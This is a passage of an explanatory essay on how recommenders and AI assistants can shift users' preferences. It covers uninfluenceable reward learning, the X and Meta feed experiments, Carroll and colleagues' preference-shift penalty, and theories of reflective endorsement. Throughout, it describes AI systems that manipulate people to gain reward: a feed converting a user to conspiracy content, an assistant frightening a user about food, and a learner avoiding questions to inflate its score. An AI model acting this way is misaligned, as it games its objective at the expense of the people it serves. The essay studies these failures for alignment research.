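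To illustrate how to get this property, they imagine telling an AI to maximize whatever reward function someone will write down and put in an envelope in an hour's time. The AI can simply write its own. But if the instruction refers to what would have been in the envelope if nobody had turned the AI on, writing its own message does it no good. More generally, designers can take any learning process, choose a default policy $\pi$, and define the correct reward function as the one the process would have produced under that policy:

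$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h)$$

When the default is inaction, this gives a version of the no-AI baseline. It improves in one respect on the formula at the start of this section, which uses fixed weights. Suppose Alice had an even chance of recovering from her illness and would have relaxed about food only if she recovered. Even after her doctor declares her healthy, the formula gives worried Alice half the weight, so the burger scores −1 and the salad 4.5. In Armstrong and colleagues' version, the recovery is evidence about which world Alice is in, so the assistant concludes that she would have relaxed by now, and orders the burger.

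They tested this construction on a simulated agent in a small grid, with a parent on either side, money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. When both parents would have said "doctor", an ordinary learner avoided asking either and went for the money. It expected a score of 4.9, because without an answer it could treat the two careers as equally likely to be right. It actually scored −0.1 by the doctor's reward function. The counterfactual agent went straight to the stethoscope and scored 0.9. An assistant trained like the ordinary learner might avoid asking Alice whether she still wants to diet.

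When the parents disagreed, the researchers counted the mother's answer as correct because their default policy was to ask her, so the counterfactual agent's better score in those cases isn't evidence that they chose the right default. A learning process that the AI can't influence can also still lead to bad outcomes. For example, Derek's assistant could predict exactly what he would have wanted and push him into poetry because of it.

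Making the learning process this secure also has a drawback. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance. When Alice tells an uninfluenceable assistant that she has changed her mind, it can treat her words only as evidence of what she would have wanted without it. If she changed her mind because the assistant soothed her, it would be right to give her words little weight. But it would discount them in the same way if it had shown her good evidence, unless she would have found that evidence anyway.

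### People whom earlier systems have shaped

All of these baselines start from the person as they are when the AI first interacts with them. If an earlier feed converted Bob and he would now remain a conspiracy theorist without further encouragement, he remains one under a new feed's inaction policy. Under no-AI baseline scoring, the new feed's best policy is then to show him conspiracy content at every step, as the old one did. A company could get this result by replacing its own feed with a new version.

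To avoid this, designers could start the baseline earlier and ask what Bob would have wanted if no recommender had ever chosen what he read. But Bob may have used such systems since he was twelve, and nobody can observe the man he would otherwise have become. Designers would also have to justify removing recommenders from the baseline while keeping television, advertising or his parents' newspaper. One reason might be that the new feed belongs to the same industry as the earlier recommenders and shouldn't benefit from their influence. But that reason is about fairness, so designers couldn't get it from a prediction of what Bob would have wanted.

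Developers could try to find the baseline by switching a system off for some of its users and watching how their preferences develop. Researchers have done this with social media feeds and measured users' political attitudes. These attitudes mix beliefs with values, so the experiments don't measure preferences alone, but they do show whether switching a system off brings back the attitudes people would have had without it.

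### Switching a feed off and on

During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. This substantially changed how much political content these users saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or on polarization. A natural conclusion was that the algorithm had little influence on people's political views.

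Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of turning the feed algorithm on and of turning it off on X, formerly Twitter, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, published in *Nature*. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, which was the default, and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. Of the 4,965 active US users who completed the study, about three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Some people therefore switched the algorithm on, some switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they already had.

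Among those who began on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions in a conservative direction:

| Outcome | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues such as immigration and crime | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 |
| Holds a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 |

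The effects in the first column are statistically significant and those in the second are not. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, switching on moved people by 0.12 standard deviations, which is small compared with the differences between participants. Switching off moved them by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The switch-off comparison involved about three times as many people, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of a detectable effect. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties.

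Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason in the accounts that people followed. The algorithm showed more posts from political activists than the chronological feed did, and fewer than half as many from news organizations. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. After seven weeks on the algorithm, people's chronological feeds would have contained about 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they had collected, so even their feeds without the algorithm were partly a result of using it.

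This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. People had chosen their original feed themselves, and those on the chronological one were somewhat older, more educated and more interested in news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and still found the asymmetry, but they acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, might explain some of it. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, a news summary of the study, reports that the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed. That is an inference from two different groups of people, because the study didn't switch anyone to the algorithmic feed and then back.

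The result on X raises the possibility that the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram had its political effect before the Meta experiment began, though it may have had no effect at all. Switching the algorithm off can't distinguish these possibilities, because attitudes would stay the same in both cases. The result on X doesn't show which is true of Meta either, because the platforms and years differ. Removing more than the algorithm may have a larger effect. Gauthier and colleagues cite a study in which people who deactivated their Facebook accounts in 2018 became less polarized, perhaps because they also stopped seeing posts from the accounts they followed.

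In the terms used for side effects, a switch-off test measures preferences under inaction from now on, whereas scoring against a no-AI baseline requires those under inaction from the start. The two give the same result if preferences return to their old course once the influence stops, as Bob's do after one step. On X, attitudes apparently didn't return within seven weeks. A developer who relied on the switch-off test there would have concluded that the algorithm had almost no influence and used attitudes it had already shifted as the baseline.

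The switch-on test comes closer, because some people stayed without the algorithm throughout. Of those who stayed on the chronological feed, 19.6 per cent called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 25.2 per cent of those who switched to the algorithmic feed. The first figure is the kind of probability the formula requires. It can't show what any one person would have thought, but that is why the formula uses probabilities. A more serious problem is that users had to choose the chronological feed deliberately, so many of those who stayed on it had probably seen the algorithmic feed before. Their answers may not show what users would have thought if they had never seen it.

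A developer could do better by keeping a randomly chosen group of new users off an algorithm from their first day, but would have to start before the algorithm became common. For chatbots it may be too late, since nearly everyone in the survey by Kirk and colleagues had used one by 2025. People in the group would also talk to friends who used the algorithm and read news by journalists who used it. The more the algorithm influenced everyone else, the less the group's preferences would resemble those people would have had without it.

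## A recommender penalized for shifting preferences

A company that tests a new feed by experiment learns how it affects people only after releasing it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed predicting these effects in advance. The developer would train a model of users on old records and simulate how their preferences would develop under the new feed. Training would then penalize the feed for any shift that differs from those the developer considers safe. Micah Carroll later led the 2024 work on DR-MDPs, but this earlier proposal still seems to be the most fully developed attempt to measure induced preference shifts and train against them.

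Companies already track how much people engage with a feed and how varied its content is, but neither measure necessarily reveals a shift in their preferences. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, simulated users who come to like whatever they see. They then built a feed that shows each user only items in the direction their tastes have just moved, which keeps their tastes moving. It scored higher than a standard feed on both engagement and variety.

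### From clicks to preferences

A feed shows someone a selection of items, called a *slate*, and records which one they pick, but it can't record their preferences. Carroll and colleagues represent the preferences at step $t$ as a list of numbers $u_t$ and each item as another list $x$. The item's value to the person is the product $x \cdot u_t$. They then assume a rule that links preferences to choices, a standard one in economics known as the conditional logit model:

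$$P(x \mid s_t, u_t) \propto s_t(x)\, e^{\beta\, x \cdot u_t}$$

Here $s_t(x)$ is the share of the slate that consists of item $x$, and $\beta$ is how predictably the person picks what they like best. Suppose half of a slate is cooking videos, which the person scores at 1, and half is politics, which they score at 0. They pick cooking 73 per cent of the time if $\beta$ is 1 and 98 per cent if $\beta$ is 4.

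Given this rule, the developer can train a neural network on the records:

1. The network takes in the slates and picks so far and outputs a probability distribution over the person's current preferences.
2. The choice rule converts this into probabilities for the person's next pick.
3. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the picks that people actually made.

To test a new feed, the developer has it produce a slate for a simulated user, samples the user's choice from the predicted probabilities, adds the slate and the choice to the user's history, and repeats. The developer combines many such runs to forecast how preferences would develop.

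The developer doesn't need to know how preferences change, because the network learns this from the records. In most earlier simulations, researchers wrote the rules for preference change by hand. But the network can't learn the choice rule in the same way. Suppose cooking falls from 98 to 73 per cent of the cooking fan's picks. If $\beta$ is still 4, the fan now values cooking only 0.25 more than politics, so their taste has changed. If $\beta$ has fallen to 1, their taste is the same and they are just choosing less carefully, perhaps because they are tired. The records fit both explanations equally well, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result about observed behaviour.

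Carroll and colleagues think inferring preferences would be too difficult without such an assumption. They found that a wrong choice rule made the network worse at predicting picks, so a developer could compare several rules and keep the one that predicts best. This comparison helps only when the rules predict different picks, and the two explanations of the cooking fan predict the same ones.

Experiments can test part of a choice rule. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes one at Netflix, which randomly assigned users to eight groups of about a million each and promoted a different category of title to each group for five weeks. The researchers used the results to check their model of how recommendations affect choices. An experiment like this can show whether a model correctly predicts what people watch when a title becomes more prominent, but not whether their tastes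 have changed.

An existing platform has already influenced its users, so Carroll and colleagues train a second network to infer a user's initial preferences from their later behaviour. A third network simulates how those preferences would have developed under a different feed. This could help a company that replaces its feed after the old one has converted Bob, because the company wouldn't have to start from his converted preferences. But the inference goes back only to his first recorded visit, and it depends on the same choice rule.

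### Safe shifts and the penalty

Carroll and colleagues name two standards they somewhat trust and treat preference changes that differ greatly from these as suspect, without trying to define which changes are good. They accept that this will penalize some harmless feeds.

The first standard is no change at all, so the safe preferences are the initial ones, $u_0$. Carroll and colleagues call this very crude, because people change anyway. The second standard is what they call *natural preference shifts*. Ideally, these would be the changes in someone who could see and consider all the content there is, without a feed narrowing the choice. Nobody can do this, so they substitute the changes a person would undergo with a feed that picks items at random, and write the resulting preferences as $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$.

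They also need a measure of how far a shift is from a safe one. They take the item $x_t$ that the person picks at each step under the feed, score it by the preferences the person has at the time, and subtract its score by the safe preferences:

$$D(u, u^{\text{safe}}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

If a food feed has taught Alice to love burgers and shows her plenty of them, the burgers score high by her current preferences and low by her initial ones, so the distance is large. The penalized feed maximizes engagement minus both distances, with weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$:

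$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}[x_t \cdot u_t] - \nu_1 D(u, u_0) - \nu_2 D(u, u^{\text{rnd}})$$

Each distance contains the engagement term $x_t \cdot u_t$, so the terms can be collected:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)\, x_t \cdot u_t + \nu_1\, x_t \cdot u_0 + \nu_2\, x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{rnd}}\right]$$

The penalty produces a weighted sum of three scores for the same items, based on the person's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had with a random feed. If $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ are both 0, this is current-preference scoring. If $\nu_1$ is 1 and $\nu_2$ is 0, it is initial-preference scoring, and if $\nu_1$ is 0 and $\nu_2$ is 1, it is no-AI baseline scoring with a random feed as the default. If $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ add up to more than 1, current preferences count negatively, so showing people what they now dislike raises the feed's score.

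Carroll and colleagues weight the three scores equally, so each $\nu$ is one third. They describe the mixture as hedging their bets about the value of preference shifts. This seems reasonable when each score has a different known fault, but the method includes no rule for setting the weights. The mixture also assumes, again, that a person's different selves measure in the same unit. In the experiment, every list of preferences has the same length, so no self can care more strongly than another.

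### The simulation

The researchers used simulated users because they had to know the users' true preferences to check whether the method recovers them. Each user's preferences are represented by a direction on a circle, and so is each item. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The users' preferences began near 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°.

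How predictably users chose depended on their preferences, with $\beta$ peaking at 1 around 80° and at 4 around 270°. As with the cooking videos, a feed earns more from people who reliably pick what they like, so it gains by shifting their preferences to 270°. An item at 270° is worth about −0.77 to someone who still prefers 130°.

The simulated users changed according to a rule from an economic theory by Douglas Bernheim and colleagues, in which people partly choose their own preferences. A user who sees mostly one kind of content expects more of it and tends to adopt preferences that make it enjoyable. With a random feed, the users' preferences drifted towards 80°.

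Carroll and colleagues recorded 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each under a mixture of feeds. They trained the network on three-quarters of them and tested it on the rest. It predicted preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules for how preferences change. It was also good at forecasting how the whole group's preferences would develop under a random feed. It was somewhat less accurate at estimating how particular users' preferences would have developed under that feed, which is the estimate the penalty requires.

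The records suited this task unusually well because about 40 per cent of the slates were exactly what the random feed would have shown. A company that has always personalized its feed would have few such records, so the network would have to forecast the effects of a feed unlike any in its training data.

The researchers then trained feeds directly on the simulated users, with and without the penalty. Each row gives the total score of the items that users picked, judged by the three sets of preferences:

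| Training | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon feed earned the most engagement by driving users far from their initial preferences and concentrating them in one region. The one-step feed pushed them the same way, but less strongly. With the penalty, the long-horizon feed kept users' preferences much closer to both safe standards, and its combined score rose from 6.33 to 16.05. Its engagement fell by 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28. Few companies would consider that drop slight, though Carroll and colleagues describe it that way. The penalized feed's engagement was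 only about 8 per cent lower than that of the unpenalized one-step feed.

A company couldn't safely train a feed this way on real people, so the researchers also trained feeds on the learned model of users. They then measured how these feeds performed with the simulated users themselves, and compared this with the model's own estimates:

| Long-horizon feed trained on the learned model | Combined score with the simulated users | Learned model's estimate |
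|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| With penalty | 15.52 | 15.15 |

### Interpreting the scores

The rise in the combined score is weak evidence that the penalty protects people, because the penalized feed was trained to maximize that score, so the rise mainly shows that the training worked. To argue that the score also measures something worth protecting, Carroll and colleagues compare it with plots of how users' preferences moved, and find that feeds with low scores caused the shifts that look most worrying. But they judged those shifts by eye, in a group of users they had designed themselves.

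The results from the learned model are more informative because the penalized feed could have exploited the model's errors and then performed badly with the simulated users. Instead, it scored 15.52, nearly as much as the feed trained directly on those users.

The model was much less accurate for the unpenalized feed. It estimated a score of 7.17, more than double the true 3.36. Most of the error came from scoring the feed's items by the random-feed preferences, where the model's estimate was 1.48 and the true figure was −1.83. One likely reason is that this feed took users into situations that were rare in the records. A developer comparing the two feeds would still have seen that the penalized one was better. But if the developer were assessing the unpenalized feed alone, the model's estimate would have made it look far less harmful than it was.

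The "distance" isn't a true distance either, because it can be negative. For the long-horizon feed with the penalty, the distance from initial preferences is 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93. This means users picked items that suited their original preferences better than their preferences at the time, and the feed got a bonus for it.

The distance can also be zero after a large shift. Suppose a feed moves someone's preferences from 130° to 270° and then shows them items at 200°. These items are 70° from both the old and the new preferences, so they score about 0.34 under either, and the distance is zero. The formula measures whether the items suit the safe preferences, so a feed can satisfy it while still changing the person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues note that developers could substitute another measure, but the reduction to three scores depends on this one.

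### Simulated users and real ones

Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-horizon feed would benefit from manipulation, and they say that not all real settings will be like this. The experiment can therefore show that the penalty works against an incentive to manipulate, but not how strong that incentive is in practice. They also expect real people to change in more complicated ways, partly through their beliefs about the world.

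Curmei and colleagues, who include Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of the penalty's inventors, object that the original work models users with Bernheim's theory without discussing whether people who use recommenders choose their preferences that way. They would base the model on effects that psychologists have measured, such as *mere exposure*, in which people come to like what they see often. In one experiment they cite, each extra viewing of a product's proportions raised its rating by about 0.2 on a seven-point scale. However, they haven't tested their own models on data from a working recommender.

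As of 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of the penalty on real users or in a richer simulator. More recent research has mainly improved the simulated users. In *SimUSER* (2025), language models simulate the users. When a feed showed 50 of them only action and horror films, they tended to rate those genres higher, especially after more than 20 pages of recommendations. This resembles the mere-exposure effect, though a language model may reproduce that effect because its training data describes it. The researchers call for further validation. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) gives each simulated user a fixed profile, taken from a real person's history, and a second profile that changes with what the feed shows. A developer could use simulators like these to test whether the penalty still works when preferences change by a different rule.

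*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) comes closest to the first step of the method. It trains recommenders on a learned model of users. When the researchers altered a user's history, for instance by changing five-star ratings to one-star, the model's predictions of engagement changed to match. But they use the model to supply engagement rewards and warn against treating it as an oracle for human behaviour.

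A field experiment suggests why a good simulation might not be enough. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on a short-video platform that reminded people to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment ended. The recommender had learned from people's behaviour during the campaign and then reinforced the habits the campaign was supposed to weaken. The study measured use, so it doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed. But a forecast that treats the new feed as fixed would miss this kind of effect, because real platforms keep retraining their feeds on the behaviour those feeds cause.

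### A random feed is still a feed

The second safe standard assumes that people shown a random feed would develop roughly as they would without a recommender. Any default is a choice, as the clickbait example showed, but a random feed can itself change people a great deal.

Suppose Bob's feed gives equal weight to his current, initial and safe preferences. If the safe preferences are those he would have if the feed did nothing, he is well protected. Once he is converted, a conspiracy item scores 100 − 100 − 100 = −100, whereas leaving him unconverted scores 30 per step. Now suppose the safe preferences are those he would have with a feed that tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to show him conspiracy content. After the first step, this feed would have converted him half the time. A conspiracy item therefore averages 0 by his random-feed preferences, and doing nothing averages −45:

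| Who judges, from the second step on | Feed does nothing, Bob unconverted | Feed shows conspiracy content, Bob converted |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's current preferences | 10 | 100 |
| Bob's initial preferences | 10 | −100 |
| Bob's random-feed preferences | −45 | 0 |
| Combined | −25 | 0 |

Converting Bob at the second step scores −200, but each later step then scores 25 more than if the feed had left him alone. Over ten steps, the best policy is to do nothing at first and then convert him, for a total of −170, compared with −195 for doing nothing throughout. The penalty meant to protect Bob therefore creates an incentive to convert him.

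A real random feed would probably contain much less conspiracy content. But the amount depends on what people have uploaded, so someone who floods a platform with one kind of content would change its safe standard.

The effect of a random feed also depends on how preferences change. In the mere-exposure model of Curmei and colleagues, each item moves a person's preferences a fixed fraction of the way towards it. If items point in all directions, their effects cancel out on average and the person's original taste fades. When each item moves preferences a tenth of the way, about 12 per cent of the original taste remains, on average, after 20 items. A random feed would turn a keen jazz fan into someone with no strong musical preferences, and this would count as a natural change under the penalty.

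Jan Hązła and colleagues used a different model, in which people move towards content they agree with and away from content they dislike. They showed that if everyone in this model sees the same randomly chosen items, the population almost certainly ends up divided between two opposite poles.

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports a large experiment that came close to giving real users a random feed. One group kept the usual personalized recommendations, while the other received recommendations based on random numbers in place of each user's preferences. Those numbers didn't resemble the tastes of the platform's users, so the second group saw posts that were less popular. The experiment didn't test the penalty, but it shows that a random feed can also differ from a personalized one in how popular its posts are. A platform using a random feed as its standard would have to decide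 whether to draw at random from all posts, from popular posts, or from some other selection.

### Holding preferences still

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, tried to leave preferences where they started. In their model, like that of Hązła and colleagues, people move towards items they like and away from items they dislike. If $p_t$ is the direction of someone's preferences and $q_t$ the direction of the item they see, then

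$$p_{t+1} \propto p_t + \eta_t\,(p_t \cdot q_t)\, q_t$$

where $\eta_t$ is how strongly people react. Maximizing engagement is almost trivial in this model. The feed can find any item the person likes even slightly and show it repeatedly, because their preferences will move towards it until they like it as much as possible. If many people receive the same few items, they lose the variety of tastes they started with.

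Dean and Morgenstern therefore reward the feed with $p_t \cdot p_0$, which is highest when the person's preferences haven't changed. This compares the preferences directly, so a shift lowers the reward even if the feed shows items that suit both the old preferences and the new ones.

Always showing the closest available item doesn't keep a person's preference in place. If someone prefers 130° and the closest item is at 110°, repeating that item pulls them to 110°. But if there is also an item at 150°, showing each with equal probability keeps them near 130°. Dean and Morgenstern show how to calculate the probabilities for larger collections. If people become less sensitive to recommendations over time, the total shortfall from a perfect score under this random selection grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With a single repeated item, it grows in proportion to the number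 of steps.

This mix is random, but the person's initial preferences determine which items it includes and how often they appear, whereas the uniformly random feed in Carroll and colleagues does not depend on the person. Choosing the mix requires knowing those preferences and the rule by which they change, while Carroll and colleagues try to learn that rule from data. It also requires suitable items. If the only two were at 110° and 120°, no mix would keep someone at 130°. Dean and Morgenstern prove that a recommender can in principle infer someone's initial preferences from their reactions, but they leave a method that copes with noisy reactions to future work.

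In Carroll and colleagues' model, only recommendations change what people like. Real people's preferences also change for other reasons, so the objective would reward a feed for reversing changes it had no part in. Side-effect penalties measured from the starting state create the same incentive. The calculation can also use a target other than the person's starting point, so a company that can hold people near 130° could instead move them to 140°, if its items allow it. Carroll and colleagues reject a system that actively keeps preferences static, which is one reason they combine initial preferences with two other standards.

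### Changes that people want

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, call the reasoning behind the penalty promising but its execution lacking. They object that the penalty can't distinguish welcome shifts from unwelcome ones. For example, one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out on good food.

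Suppose a recipe feed could teach him to like mushrooms by suggesting them a few times, and a random feed would never do so. Say he rates a mushroom dish at −1 now and would rate it at 1 once he had learned to like it, while he rates his usual pasta at 0.5 throughout. Even after he has learned to like mushrooms, a mushroom dish gets a combined score of 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 and the pasta gets 1.5, so the penalized feed keeps suggesting pasta. It would do the same for someone who was glad to dislike mushrooms, because none of the three scores measures what he wants to like.

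The penalty can permit a welcome change if the initial or random-feed preferences already favour the content that causes it, but it can also permit an unwelcome change if engagement rises enough. Under the do-nothing standard, the feed left Bob alone when he would score each conspiracy item at 100 after his conversion. If he would score each one at 300 instead, its combined score after his conversion would be 300 − 100 − 100 = 100. Over ten steps, converting him at once would then score 600, compared with 300 for leaving him alone. The penalty therefore discourages manipulation but doesn't rule it out. A developer could increase the penalty's weights, but that would also make it harder for the feed to teach anyone to like mushrooms.

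Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender that could predict how an item would change someone should ask for their consent before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred and let them correct mistakes. Someone whose clicks suggested a new passion for 1970s musicals could say that this didn't reflect what they wanted, and the system could treat the clicks as an anomaly. Carroll and colleagues' forecasting method could in principle supply the predictions for such a warning, but they would be only as reliable as the model behind them. Ashton and Franklin concede that these measures wouldn't end manipulation, because a recommender could also influence what people want to like and then get their consent to the other changes.

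## Changes the person would endorse on reflection

The researcher who dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them would welcome help changing his taste. Many people think Diana's AI trainer helps her in a similar way. They object when a feed turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but they approve, or half approve, when the trainer nudges a tired Diana off her couch against her wishes and she is glad afterward. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the two cases are mathematically identical, so no rule that uses only the reward functions and how they change can approve of one and object to the other.

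Carroll and colleagues add that if a single model started at random in one case or the other, every objective would go wrong in at least one of them. Taken literally, this is too strong, because the two cases would have differently named states in that model, and a designer could write a rule that nudges Diana and leaves Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues allow such tailored rules for small examples. But the designer must first decide each case by hand, and a news feed can push people towards hobbies, holidays and political parties that nobody thought to list.

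The verdict on Diana is also less settled than the contrast suggests. When Carroll and colleagues label the policies in their examples, they call leaving her alone more or less desirable and say that nudging her is hard to assess. They assume opposite verdicts only for the sake of argument. That is enough, because a general rule is doubtful if someone can reasonably judge the two cases differently.

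### Which facts the model leaves out

Carroll and colleagues accept that a good model would include whatever fact distinguishes the two cases, but they doubt that this principle helps much in practice. A developer who asked Bob and Diana to rate each action could easily get the same numbers from both, and would have to know what else to ask to tell them apart. Even their true reward functions might match, because nothing determines how energized Diana's reward of 100 compares with converted Bob's.

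The reply still raises a useful question about which facts matter, and we can vary the stories to find out. Truth seems to be one of them. Conspiracy theories are mostly false, whereas a nudge to go for a run makes no claim about the world. If the feed had shown Bob sound evidence that a company had hidden a chemical leak, and he came to want more such reporting, far fewer people would object. The person's welfare also matters. If the trainer left Diana running on an injured knee and unable to rest, nobody would be reassured by her being glad about the change.

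Consent matters too. Diana presumably chose to use a personal trainer, and trainers push people. If someone had installed the trainer on her phone without asking, its nudges would look more like harassment. Finally, Diana may have wanted to want the exercise. Someone can dread getting off the couch and wish she didn't. Bob, before his conversion, has no wish to start wanting conspiracy content.

A developer who uses truth or welfare as the standard has to decide what is true or what is good for someone, perhaps against that person's own opinion. Diana herself decides what she wants to want, so many philosophers have started with that kind of preference.

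### Preferences that survive reflection

Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), argued that being a person involves having desires about one's own desires. He compared a drug addict who wants not to act on his craving with another who has the same craving and is content with it. They may behave identically, but the first addict is acting against a wish that he identifies with. On this view, an assistant that helps an addict resist the drug supports the first but interferes with the second.

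This could separate Bob from Diana, as long as Diana does have the wish. But a desire about a desire can change as well. Converted Bob wants conspiracy content and is glad that he wants it. Carroll and colleagues describe an answer from the economist David George, who argued in 2001 that most preference changes affect only what people want, not what they want to want. In such cases, we can judge the change by the unchanged wish, such as Diana's wish to be active, if she had it before the nudge and still has it afterwards. But Bob's wants and his wishes about them have changed together, so he has no unchanged wish to judge the change by.

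In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by asking which would remain if a person repeatedly and vividly considered all the relevant facts. The test doesn't depend on what people happen to wish. Alice's craving for fast food might fade if she kept picturing what it does to her arteries. If it didn't, it would pass the test, and her assistant would have no ground for calling it a mistake. Bob's taste for conspiracy content would probably fail, since it depends on his believing the theories.

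But what a fully informed person wants for herself can be a poor guide to what the actual person needs. An Alice who knew every fact about nutrition would have no desire to read about it, but the actual Alice might badly need to. In *Facts and Values* (1986), Peter Railton addressed this by appealing to what the informed Alice would want the actual Alice to want, given the actual Alice's ignorance and weak will. The informed Alice could eat one biscuit and stop, but she might still tell the actual Alice to keep biscuits out of the house.

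Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the idea to AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a very powerful AI should aim at what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they hoped to be, and had developed further together. He had humanity as a whole in mind, but Carroll and colleagues note that the same reasoning can apply to one person. His idealization is more ambitious than Brandt's because it improves the person's character as well as their information.

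### Scoring by one privileged set of preferences

Carroll and colleagues give all such proposals the same formal counterpart, which they call *privileged reward*. The designer picks one condition $\theta^*$ as the correct judge, and the AI chooses the policy with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta^*}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Initial-preference scoring is the special case in which $\theta^*$ is the person's condition at the start. If $\theta^*$ is instead the condition of an idealized self, usually no policy could bring it about. Roderick Firth's 1952 theory of an ideal observer resembles these proposals. His observer must know everything and imagine everything perfectly, so nobody can interview one.

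Carroll and colleagues see two ways to approximate the preferences a person would endorse on reflection. A developer could collect ordinary feedback and correct it for human error, or put people in conditions where they make no errors. The second isn't feasible, and the first requires a theory of which choices are errors. They cite 2015 work by Owain Evans and colleagues as an attempt at the first. It tries to infer what people really prefer from behaviour that includes lapses, such as eating a doughnut they had meant to avoid. But if Alice orders fast food, she may have changed her mind, and the method can classify the order as a lapse only because its designers assumed that people lapse in this way. The designers have to decide what separates a lapse from a change of mind before the method can correct anything.

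Even if the developer somehow has the right reward function, the AI can still move the person away from the preferences that function describes. The poet example showed this for a snapshot, and the same reasoning applies to an ideal judge. Say that reflective Alice scores a healthy meal at 5 and a burger at −2. If the assistant gives her honest advice, she eats well half the time, for an average of 1.5. If it makes her terrified of food, she eats well 95 per cent of the time, for an average of 4.65, so an assistant that maximizes her score will frighten her.

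Alice now has a fear of food that reflective Alice would never want her to have. If reflective Alice deducted, say, 20 points for the act of frightening her, the penalty would be too small to outweigh the gain over a hundred meals, because the fear gains 3.15 points per meal, or 315 points in total.

The formula satisfies the preferences of an ideal self, but that doesn't ensure that the AI makes only the changes the ideal self would approve. To ensure this, a designer could ask reflective Alice to judge whole histories, including how her own preferences change. She could then score the terrified Alice's history as a disaster. An objective in a DR-MDP can take this form, but the designer would need to know what reflective Alice thinks about every way in which she might change.

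### Bob endorses his conversion too

*Reflective endorsement*, in the sense of approval by the person when informed and thinking clearly, still depends on which version of the person does the approving. The candidates give different answers:

| Who judges the change | Bob's conversion | Diana's nudge |
|---|---|---|
| The person before it | Against | Against |
| The person after it | For | For |
| An informed, calm version whom the AI has not influenced | Probably against | Perhaps for |

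Asking the person before or after the change doesn't help to tell the cases apart, because the answers follow directly from the numbers, which match in both cases. Asking only afterwards is more dangerous, for the same reason that training on later ratings is dangerous. Asking only beforehand protects Bob, but it also lets Diana reject, when she is tired, a change that she might want at any other time of day.

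The uninfluenced, informed self is a better standard, and a developer can sometimes come close to consulting it. Suppose the trainer asks Diana one rested morning, "When you're tired tonight, you'll resent my nudges for five minutes and be glad for the rest of the evening. Should I nudge you anyway?" If she agrees, it has her approval from before the influence. If the feed tells Bob just as frankly that it can turn him into a conspiracy theorist and that he will enjoy being one, he will refuse. Asking a truthful question in advance therefore distinguishes two cases that couldn't be told apart by their reward numbers.

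It works because the trainer's question is short and true, and because Diana can picture the evening it describes. In other cases, someone has to estimate what an informed and uninfluenced person would say. If the AI makes the estimate, it has an incentive to conclude that people would approve of whatever earns it the most reward. If it informs people instead, it has to choose what to tell them and how to word it, which also influences them. The idea of an uninfluenced self also has the same problem as the no-AI baseline, since Bob may have spent years using other feeds before this one asked him anything.

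The AI also cannot ask about everything. A companion chatbot that warned its user before each remark that might affect what he wants would interrupt itself too often to hold a conversation.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

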